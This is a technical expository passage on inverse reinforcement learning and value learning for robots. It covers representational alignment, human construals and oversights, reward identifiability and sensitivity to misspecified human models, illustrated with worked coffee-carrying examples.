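Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have compared representations for much longer than roboticists have. They ask whether items that are similar in one system are also similar in the other, usually without trying to recover one representation from the other. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work. The best-known method, representational similarity analysis, computes the distance between every pair of items in each system and correlates the two sets of distances. The systems don't need to share any features, and researchers can use people's similarity ratings in place of distances.

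Tian and colleagues apply the same idea to robots. They define a representation by the set of video triplets in which it places the first video closer to the second than to the third. Two representations are aligned if their sets agree.

The sum and difference pass both tests on the four coffee routes. The routes form a square when plotted as points in the person's representation. Using the sum and difference only rotates and enlarges this square, so the correlation between the distances is 1.

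The measures disagree if the robot has both of the person's features but with laptop nearness multiplied by ten. Linear recovery is still perfect, because F can divide by ten. But the correlation between distances falls to 0.50, which is the same, to two decimal places, as for a robot with laptop nearness alone. The correlation therefore barely distinguishes a robot that has the body feature on a small scale from one that doesn't have it.

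Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a similar case. One system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, while another does the reverse. Both contain the same information, but regression rates them as identical while similarity analysis rates them as very different.

Linear recovery indicates which goals a robot can express, and the robot with the rescaled laptop feature can express every goal the person might have. But the feature's scale also affects which goal the robot learns. In the earlier maximum entropy example, laptop nearness and body nearness were equal on every route, and the robot split a penalty of 1.05 evenly between them. If laptop nearness is ten times larger, its weight grows ten times faster, and each unit of that weight also counts ten times as much. The robot then attributes about 1.04 of the penalty to the laptop and 0.01 to the person's body. Similarity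 is therefore useful too, because it gives some indication of which goal the robot will favour when the demonstrations fit several.

Recovery also has a direction. A camera image may contain everything in the person's representation and more, in which case the person's representation can be recovered from the image but not the reverse. Similarity analysis is symmetric, so it can't show which of the two contains more.

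The results of both kinds of measure depend on choices the researcher makes. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that even linear regression can be too flexible. For example, if a robot represents each of four routes only by its own label, a linear regression can recover any features of those routes perfectly, even though the robot has learned nothing about a fifth route. The test on held-out trajectories in SIRL matters for this reason. With similarity measures, different ways of estimating the same measure can give quite different scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking whether the conclusions agree.

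Roboticists also use "aligned" in another sense. In *HARP-VLA* (2026), a representation is human-robot aligned if it places a video of a person doing a task close to a video of a robot doing the same task. This helps a robot learn from recordings of people. But such a representation could match the two videos perfectly and still leave out how near the cup comes to anyone's body.

### Does a human-like representation help a robot learn what people value?

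A robot can behave well without closely matching a person's representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list. A closer match also doesn't always improve performance. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship, in which models with very high or very low alignment learned new tasks from fewer examples than models in between.

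Learning what people value might be a special case, because what is learned comes from people. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with written descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at a post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers then collected similarity ratings for the same actions from 16 embedding models and several versions of GPT, and gave each set of ratings to a simple learning program as its fixed representation.

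The program was offered ten actions at a time, chose one and received a reward based on that action's morality rating. It practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback, so it had to predict their ratings from those of similar actions. For example, if it had been penalised for stealing sweets, it should also avoid other kinds of theft.

Wynn and colleagues work out why similarity matters here. In their simplest case, the program knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to predict the rating of a third:

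prediction = c(y₁ + y₂) / (v + k)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each known one, k is the similarity of the known actions to each other, and v is a constant. If the program's value of c is wrong, its prediction is wrong in the same proportion. An equal error in k affects the prediction less.

Consistent with this, programs with more human-like similarities chose better among the unfamiliar actions, with a correlation of 0.63 between alignment and average reward. When the researchers counted only the similarities between practised and unfamiliar actions, the correlation rose to 0.77. They repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. Alignment helped with eight, but not with judging how difficult an action is. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for ratings averaged over 20 people to capture it.

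The benefit was smaller during practice. For four of the qualities, programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were rated just below 50 and that the programs chose far fewer of the worst actions.

As a check, the program also earned reward for choosing actions with long descriptions. A representation based on length then averaged a reward of 80, against 70 for the human one. For morality, the human representation scored 80 and the one based on length scored 44. So a human-like representation helps when the reward comes from human judgement, but it isn't better for everything.

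The evidence is weaker for more capable systems. When nine chat models chose the actions themselves, the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, partly because nearly all of them already avoided the immoral options. The experiment also used text rather than robots and measured alignment by similarity rather than recovery.

For robots, the best direct evidence comes from the ten participants in the SIRL study. Bobu and colleagues used each person's preferences between trajectories to train a reward, starting from either the similarity-based embedding or a random one. Rewards built on the similarity-based embedding predicted new preferences better (p = 0.025). They also did better when the researchers left that person's own similarity answers out of the training (p = 0.043), which suggests that people's representations were similar enough for one person's answers to help another.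 But everyone had heard the same description of the same two features, so the study doesn't show how similar their representations would have been without it.

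## What if the demonstrator did not see or attend to everything?

Suppose a stack of books hides the laptop from the person at the coffee table. They would hate to spill coffee on it, but they don't know it's there, so they take route A, right past it. The robot's camera is higher and detects the laptop. As in the first coffee example, the robot gives "short route" a probability of 0.94. This time it had the right feature and the right goal was on its list, but it wrongly assumed that the person also knew the laptop was there.

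People also overlook things in plain view. For example, someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may let it drift towards a laptop they care about. A robot that doesn't account for this will mistake these oversights for preferences.

### Planning with a simplified picture

Cognitive scientists call the simplified picture of a task that a person plans with a construal. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed a theory of which details people keep, and *Nature* published the final version in 2022. The theory, value-guided construal, treats a task as a collection of causes and effects, such as walking into a couch or dragging a coffee table. A construal c is a subset of these effects, and its value is

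VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only the effects in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real world, and |c| is the number of effects they must keep in mind. If the person leaves a couch out of their construal, it can't influence their plan, but they can still trip over it.

The theory implies that people will sometimes ignore things they care about. Suppose that keeping the laptop in mind takes the person 1 unit of effort, and that they put a penalty of 0.75 on laptop nearness instead of 2. Route A's total penalty is then 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 and route B's is 2, so they would choose route B if they thought about the laptop. But the effort of thinking about it raises route B's total to 3, so they do better by ignoring the laptop and taking route A at 2.5. A robot watching them would see no sign that they care about the laptop.

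To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people navigate twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, are worth representing. In another experiment, some obstacles mattered for planning but lay far from the best path. Afterwards, the 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one they thought was correct. The theory again predicted their accuracy.

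To test whether the planners only remembered what they had looked at or walked past, the researchers had 88 other people look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning anything, and 80 others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. The theory still helped to predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered.

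It is less clear how people arrive at a good construal. To find out exactly how much ignoring the couch would worsen a plan, a person has to plan with the couch included, which is the work that ignoring it was meant to avoid. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people imagine moving along a path, look slightly ahead, and add an obstacle to their construal only when the imagined path is about to hit it.

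Chen and colleagues reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' experiments in which obstacles stayed hidden until the person moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues also asked people to predict where a ball would land after falling through obstacles. People tended to remember obstacles that the ball would hit, even ones that didn't affect where it landed. The just-in-time model predicted their memory well (r = 0.84), while value-guided construal predicted roughly the opposite pattern (r = −0.65).

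In both theories, people leave things out, but what a robot can conclude from this depends on the theory. Under value-guided construal, people mostly ignore things that would make little difference to how well they do. Under the just-in-time account, they may settle on a route without finding out whether another would suit them better, so the robot can infer less about their goals from the routes they didn't take.

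### Inferring the picture along with the goal

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, have the robot infer the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The reward function is R, and the real world's transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The person plans with a simplified version of T, written T̃. For each pair of R and T̃, the robot computes how likely the person's actions would be if they believed T̃ and planned almost optimally for R. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that T̃ equals T.

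In one example, Alice wants a coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. A robot that infers only her reward concludes that she prefers the fast food restaurant.

Rane and colleagues simulated such people in three small grid worlds. In the hardest case, the person didn't know about the shortcuts, and only one of the three grids let them reach their favourite place without a shortcut. So they went to their favourite place once and to the other place twice. The reward-only method inferred with high confidence that they preferred the other place, while the joint method inferred the right preference.

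A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose Alice goes to the bakery once, when it is outside the courtyard, and to the fast food restaurant twice, when the bakery is inside. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. The table gives the probability of all three trips.

| | Alice prefers the bakery | Alice prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the building is unlocked | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
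| She doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A robot that considers only the first row assigns a probability of 0.90 to "prefers fast food". A robot that starts with equal probabilities on all four cells assigns 0.83 to "prefers the bakery". If Alice doesn't know about the shortcut, she had no choice on the two fast food trips, so only the bakery trip is evidence of her taste.

The joint method therefore depends on data from that trip. If the bakery had been in the courtyard all three times and Alice had always gone for fast food, the same calculation would have given "prefers fast food" a probability of 0.63.

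Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a robot can lose by ignoring construals, using a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

performance gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

The performance gap is the difference in true reward between a robot that models the construal and one that assumes T̃ equals T. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty available in a single step.

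The last term measures how wrong the person's beliefs are about what each action leads to. For each state and action, we add up the absolute differences between the real probabilities of the next states and the probabilities the person believes, then take the largest total. Walking into the unlocked building takes Alice inside with probability 1, but she believes it would leave her outside with probability 1. These differences add up to 2, so being wrong about a single door is enough to give the term its maximum value.

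With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the bound for Alice's door is 180. But total discounted rewards then lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. The bound is informative only when the mismatch is below about 0.22.

In Viano and colleagues' worked example, the actual gap is only 1 − γ times the bound, or a tenth of it when γ = 0.9, although they describe the bound as tight. They also proved the result for an expert who really acts under different conditions, such as a driver in a different car, whereas Alice walks through the same city as the robot but is wrong about it. The formula is useful for showing that the risk can increase with longer horizons, higher stakes and bigger misunderstandings. The simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals does lead to wrong conclusions.

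Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people replays of the simulated paths and asked what each traveller preferred and whether they had realised they could use the shortcuts. In the three easier scenarios, 98–99% inferred the preference correctly, and 70% did in the hardest one. People's judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the reward-only method's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The result in the hardest scenario is more convincing than the correlations, because most people inferred the preference correctly while the reward-only method was confidently wrong.

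The instructions had told participants that travellers might not pay attention to the shortcuts, and that some places could therefore seem out of reach. So the study shows that people can reason about someone's construal when prompted, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

A robot might try to explain behavior without construals by treating an oversight as an odd preference. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried this with a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the reward-only method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving over ice between traffic cones and adjust how random and far-sighted the driver was. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The best imitation largely avoided the second patch, behaved more erratically and sometimes never reached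 its destination. A more elaborate reward might have fitted better, but it would still have described someone who likes ice, and a robot using it would have sought out ice in other places.

### Looking after one thing and neglecting another

Merker and colleagues consider a person who knows about the laptop and cares about it, but doesn't manage to control everything at once. They give each feature its own rationality parameter:

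P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here βᵢ is how reliably the person attends to feature i, and θᵢ and φᵢ(τ) are that feature's weight and total, as before. With a single β, the robot would have to assume that the person was equally careful about every feature.

The two unknowns appear only as the product βᵢθᵢ. If the person cares a lot about the laptop but pays it no attention, βᵢ is zero, and if they pay attention to it but don't care about it, θᵢ is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so each trajectory has the same probability in both, and the robot can't learn which is true from more demonstrations of the same kind.

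The robot can still work out which features to ask about. A feature's value tends to vary less between demonstrations when people control it than when they neglect it. How much variation is normal depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for each possible combination of attended features and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator did or didn't attend to it. The robot compares a real person's demonstrations with these records to find the most probable set of neglected features. If the list of features is long, a language model first removes those that people are unlikely to care about.

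Low variation doesn't guarantee that the person was paying attention. Someone who absent-mindedly carries the cup along the same path every time will produce very little variation in laptop nearness. Variation will also be very low, whoever carries the cup, if the laptop is in a corner that no sensible route approaches.

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it asks for new demonstrations that focus on it, saying, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop." Merker and colleagues call the whole procedure ambiguity-sensitive querying. To learn the weights, the robot uses a low β for laptop distance in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations. For the features it didn't ask about, it does the reverse. The robot fits a single set of weights θ to both groups of demonstrations, so the new ones largely determine the weight on laptop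 distance.

Asking the person for new demonstrations that focus on the laptop should, in principle, separate inattention from indifference, because an indifferent person's new demonstrations should show no consistent concern for it. But the request may suggest that the laptop ought to matter, and an indifferent person might steer around it just to be helpful. Merker and colleagues propose that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

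They tested the method on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more about the features the robot asked about. When one feature was missing, the robot learned a better reward than robots that asked about random features, and did almost as well as a robot that had the correct answer from the start. When two were missing, it had an advantage for all six possible pairs, though the size of the advantage varied. The simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so real people are a harder test.

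In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways, and the researchers measured how much each person's demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Asked for a demonstration without guidance | −0.018 |
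| Showed the path it would currently take | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the improvement is only about 2% of the range. The comparison is also confounded, because the robot used separate values of β only after naming a feature, when it had grounds to assume what the person was attending to. When Merker and colleagues removed the separate values, the result for naming the feature fell to −0.017, about the same as the others. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations, and there is less evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

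When the robot named a feature, people responded by controlling the other features less tightly, but they understood the request in different ways. When asked about the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and passed closer to it than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. As a result, the average distance hardly changed. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

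The researchers had told all participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from people and electronics. The robot always named the feature neglected in its initial demonstrations. The study therefore didn't test whether the robot can detect neglect from the variation in real people's demonstrations, or recognise when someone really doesn't care about a feature.

### The cost of allowing for oversights

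Suppose the coffee robot assumes a 20% chance that the person hasn't noticed the laptop. Someone who wants to protect the laptop takes route A with probability 0.05 if they have noticed it and 0.73 if they haven't, for a weighted average of 0.18. After seeing route A, the robot gives "short route" a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.94, which is reasonably lower because the person may have missed the laptop.

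But if the robot never learns whether the person has seen the laptop, the probability of "short route" never rises above 0.83, even after the person takes route A a thousand times. Someone who hasn't noticed the laptop behaves the same as someone who doesn't care about it, so the limit depends entirely on the 20% that the robot assumed at the start. The robot also learns slightly less from people who avoid the laptop. One demonstration of route B now gives "protect the laptop" a probability of 0.75, down from 0.78.

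The problem grows with the number of mistaken beliefs the robot considers. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers what people believe about how a system responds to their controls. If the robot has seen only one task, it can explain any action by assuming that the person expected that action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues address this by observing people on several tasks with known goals and assuming that people's beliefs stay fairly close to reality. They found that the beliefs were usually too difficult to learn when the goals were also unknown. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) reports successfully inferring both together, but only for a simulated agent.

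Even when the robot knows the reward, some oversights are hard to detect. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to infer these tendencies from their driving. This worked well for cones, which carry a small penalty when hit, but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their tendency, which made that tendency harder to infer. A robot may therefore have trouble predicting who will overlook the most dangerous things.

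Rane and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by limiting their method to two construals, one with the shortcuts and one without. They acknowledge that such a simple model would be insufficient for a real scene, which has countless features that someone might or might not have noticed.

Changing what the person knows often helps the robot infer their goal. Suppose the coffee robot points out the laptop after the first demonstration and then asks for another. If the person takes route A again, the probability of "short route" rises to 0.98, compared with 0.83 after a second route A without the warning. If they switch to route B, the probability of "protect the laptop" rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

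## With the right features, can the goal be recovered?

The coffee robot can't infer from a choice between routes A and B whether someone is protecting the laptop or themselves, even if it has features for both and the person has noticed everything on the table. Route B is one unit longer than route A and reduces nearness to the laptop and nearness to the person by two units each, so even a thousand choices of route B would let the robot learn only about the two penalties combined.

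Routes C and D separate them, because route D has 2 units less laptop nearness than route C but 2 units more body nearness. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, with a penalty of 1 on length, 2 on body nearness and none on laptop nearness. After enough demonstrations, the robot knows how often they take each route, and the logarithm of the odds gives the difference in cost. If l, p and b are the penalties on length, laptop nearness and body nearness, the robot has two equations:

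−l + 2p + 2b = 3 (from choosing B over A)

l − 2p + 2b = 5 (from choosing C over D)

Adding the two equations gives b = 2, so the robot can infer that the person is protecting their body, but not yet whether they also care about the laptop. A length penalty of 1 with no laptop penalty fits both equations, but so does a length penalty of 3 with a laptop penalty of 1. A third table with two routes that differ only in length would settle this.

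The same reasoning applies to any linear reward. If Δ is the difference in features between two options, the log-odds of the person's choice are β θ·Δ. If v·Δ is zero for every pair of options, changing the weights θ in the direction v leaves the choice probabilities the same, so no amount of data can reveal the change. Such a direction exists unless the differences span the feature space, which requires as many independent differences as there are features. If they do span it, the reward is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it up to harmless differences, in this case its overall scale.

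However, "enough data" can mean many demonstrations. Someone with a body penalty of 2 takes route D about 0.7 times in 100, and someone with a penalty of 2.5 takes it about 0.25 times in 100. For both people, the most likely result of 100 demonstrations is 100 choices of route C. Demonstrations are more informative when the routes are more evenly matched. If avoiding 2 units of body nearness added 4 units of length and changed nothing else, the first person would take the detour 50% of the time and the second 73%.

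### Rewards without a list of features

A robot that learns a separate reward for every state has many more ways to explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 exactly which rewards make an observed policy π optimal. For every action a, the reward R has to satisfy

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The matrices P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state if the person keeps following π. The condition therefore means that no single change of action would improve on the policy. Any constant reward satisfies it, including a reward of zero everywhere.

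*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates trivial ambiguities in the reward from ones that observing the agent in new environments can remove. The trivial ones arise because adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which behavior is optimal. Other ambiguities come from the environment. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might also value a square y, but less, and pass through y only when y lies on a shortest path to x. Adding walls that lengthen the path to x can show whether the agent would go to y instead.

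A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as replacing a reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends.

Suppose someone can move a cup from a counter to a table directly or by way of a shelf. Each move has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the shelf and zero elsewhere.

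| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counter to table | −1 | −1 |
| Counter to shelf | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Shelf to table | −1 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
| Total for the direct route | −1 | −1 |
| Total by way of the shelf | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 | 8 + 0.9 × (−11) = −1.9 |

Someone with the shaped reward likes putting the cup on the shelf and strongly dislikes taking it off, while someone with the original reward doesn't care about the shelf. But both make the same choices, even if they choose noisily, because their total rewards are equal.

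The cancellation depends on γ. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.8, the shaped reward gives the shelf route 8 − 8.8 = −0.8, which beats the direct route. Under the original reward, the shelf route gets −1.8, and the direct route is still better.

### One environment or several

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward remains unknown when the robot has perfect knowledge of a person's policy in one environment. Their person follows a step-by-step version of the Boltzmann model, with a noise level λ that the robot knows. The rewards that fit are exactly

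r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s) is the value of a state, meaning the total future reward the person can expect from it, including a bonus for varying their actions. We can choose v however we like, and each choice gives a different reward that fits the policy perfectly.

An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy gives only three independent numbers per state, because the probabilities of the four actions add up to one. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state's value. An action may be attractive because it is rewarding in itself or because of where it leads, and we can't tell which from one environment unless we restrict the reward.

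Demonstrations in a second environment can make the goal recoverable if the person's reward is the same there but their discount factor or the consequences of their actions differ. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if some shaping in one environment produces the same reward as some shaping in the other.

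In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. They build a matrix from the discount factors and transition probabilities of both environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, the reward was identifiable when the environments differed only in how often a move went astray, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. It was also identifiable when they differed only in the discount factor. But if the environments are very similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

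If the robot can design the environments, it may need only a few. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an agent that always acts optimally. It first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. One environment can test many states at once, so estimating the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the reward range takes about 21 environments. A real robot can't rearrange a kitchen so freely. In mazes where rewards ranged from 0 to 10 and the experimenter could only move walls, the best method using a single maze had an average error above 5 on the square it misjudged most.

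Demonstrations can't reveal a preference about something the person's actions never affect, no matter how many environments they cover. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state. Someone carrying coffee may love sunshine, but their route doesn't affect the weather, so it can't reveal that preference.

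Failing to identify the reward doesn't always affect what the robot does. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with a changing wind. The reward was never identifiable, but after observing experts under four different wind patterns, the robot could plan optimally for any other pattern. But a preference the person can't act on becomes important if the robot can act on it, for example if the robot controls music that the person couldn't turn off.

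Features can make an unidentifiable reward identifiable. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With a separate reward for every state and action, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

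### Which ambiguities matter in a new place

Skalse and colleagues compare what a data source leaves undetermined with what the robot needs to know. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, demonstrations from someone who follows the Boltzmann model leave potential shaping undetermined, but potential shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal in the same environment.

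Another ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose moving the cup quickly spills the coffee half the time, and the person's reward is −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise. The average reward for moving quickly is −5. A reward of +10 for a spill and −20 for no spill has the same average. The person chooses how fast to move but not whether the coffee spills, so they would behave the same way under either reward. If the robot then uses a fuller cup that always spills, the true reward for moving quickly is −10, but the robot may have learned +10.

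Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one, we can choose any average reward for that action and find a reward function that produces it there while still fitting the old behaviour perfectly. The result holds only if rewards depend on an action's outcome. If they depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears, but the robot can't represent the difference between a spill and a safe delivery that follow the same movement.

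Asking people to compare outcomes helps. If they compare short clips of every possible transition and make mistakes at the rate the Boltzmann model predicts, their answers determine each transition's reward. Perfectly reliable answers are less informative because they reveal only the order of someone's preferences. Someone who always prefers punctual coffee to late coffee, and late coffee to a spill, hasn't told the robot what risk of a spill is worth taking to be on time. The robot can infer this from how often people make mistakes, since under the Boltzmann model they make more when two options are close in value.

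The robot also learns nothing from demonstrations about situations that people never reach. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited data doesn't constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions at all. If the robot can reach places the person couldn't, the reward it infers there comes from its features, its prior or the way its neural network generalizes.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

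All these results assume that the robot knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The robot observes only the policy p(R).

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. It can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Someone who takes route B may want to keep the coffee away from their body and plan well. Or they may want it as close as possible and reliably choose the worst plan, or want nothing and act from habit. Observing them in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can account for their behaviour in every environment.

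A robot that prefers the simplest explanation of someone's behavior still can't tell whether they are pursuing a goal or its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing an explanation takes only a minus sign on the reward and another on the planner, which makes the program barely longer.

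The habit explanation does even better by this measure. Any program that explains the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the habit explanation contains almost nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of human biases would be longer, because it must also describe how far people fall short of their goals in each situation. They present this claim as a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

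The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour alone. One is the Boltzmann model's usual requirement that β be positive, which rules out people who reliably choose badly. Behaviour can't confirm this, because a negative β with the opposite costs gives the same predictions, but it seems a safe assumption. Rane and colleagues made another when they limited the robot to two construals. The impossibility result applies to a robot with no such restrictions. People routinely infer each other's goals, so they must be using some restrictions too.

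### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so robots need some tolerance for error. *Human irrationality* shows how an inaccurate model can mislead a robot. In its grid world, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes the person considered both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better.

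In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how large such errors can be even if the robot knows the person's policy perfectly. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if one reward is the negative of the other.

They prove that if the robot assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the person's, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. In the shelf example, suppose the person has the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.9, so the direct route is best for them. A robot that assumes 0.8 calculates that the shelf route would be best for someone with that reward, so it treats the person's direct route as evidence against the shaped reward. If we raise Φ at the shelf from 10 to 100, the same reversal happens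 when the robot assumes 0.89.

Skalse and Abate prove the same limit for a robot that is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions. In their analysis, a wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the reward. But overestimating β can still be damaging when the robot has only a few demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate's third result concerns small errors in the observed policy. Someone who slightly prefers route A might take it 50.1% of the time, while someone who slightly prefers route B might take route A 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in these frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This is the largest possible mistake on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale doesn't measure how strong preferences are. But it matters little to the person, who hardly cares which route the robot takes.

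The results about discounting and consequences are more worrying, but they also concern the worst case over a very large set of rewards. At a discount factor of 0.89, the example needed rewards of 89 and −101 that almost cancel. A robot whose reward depends only on where the cup arrives couldn't learn them, because the direct move and the move from the shelf both end at the table and so must get the same reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of these failures, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

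Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first show that a robot can be completely misled when a person's behaviour differs from its model only at the exact movements in the recorded demonstrations. Because movements vary continuously, these differences can be so narrow that the model still matches the person's behaviour almost exactly overall. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model at precisely the movements that were recorded.

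To exclude such cases, they assume strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward weights, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. They then prove that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model of the person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person visits. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error in the reward weights is at most 0.2, and a more accurate model lowers that limit. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward, including when they derived the bias from real people's demonstrations.

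The assumption is stronger than it looks, because Hong and colleagues require the curvature for every situation and action and also assume that only one set of weights fits best. Even a choice between routes A and B violates the curvature condition. Lowering the laptop penalty and raising the body penalty by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so there is no curvature in that direction. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between weights, because two sets of weights can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

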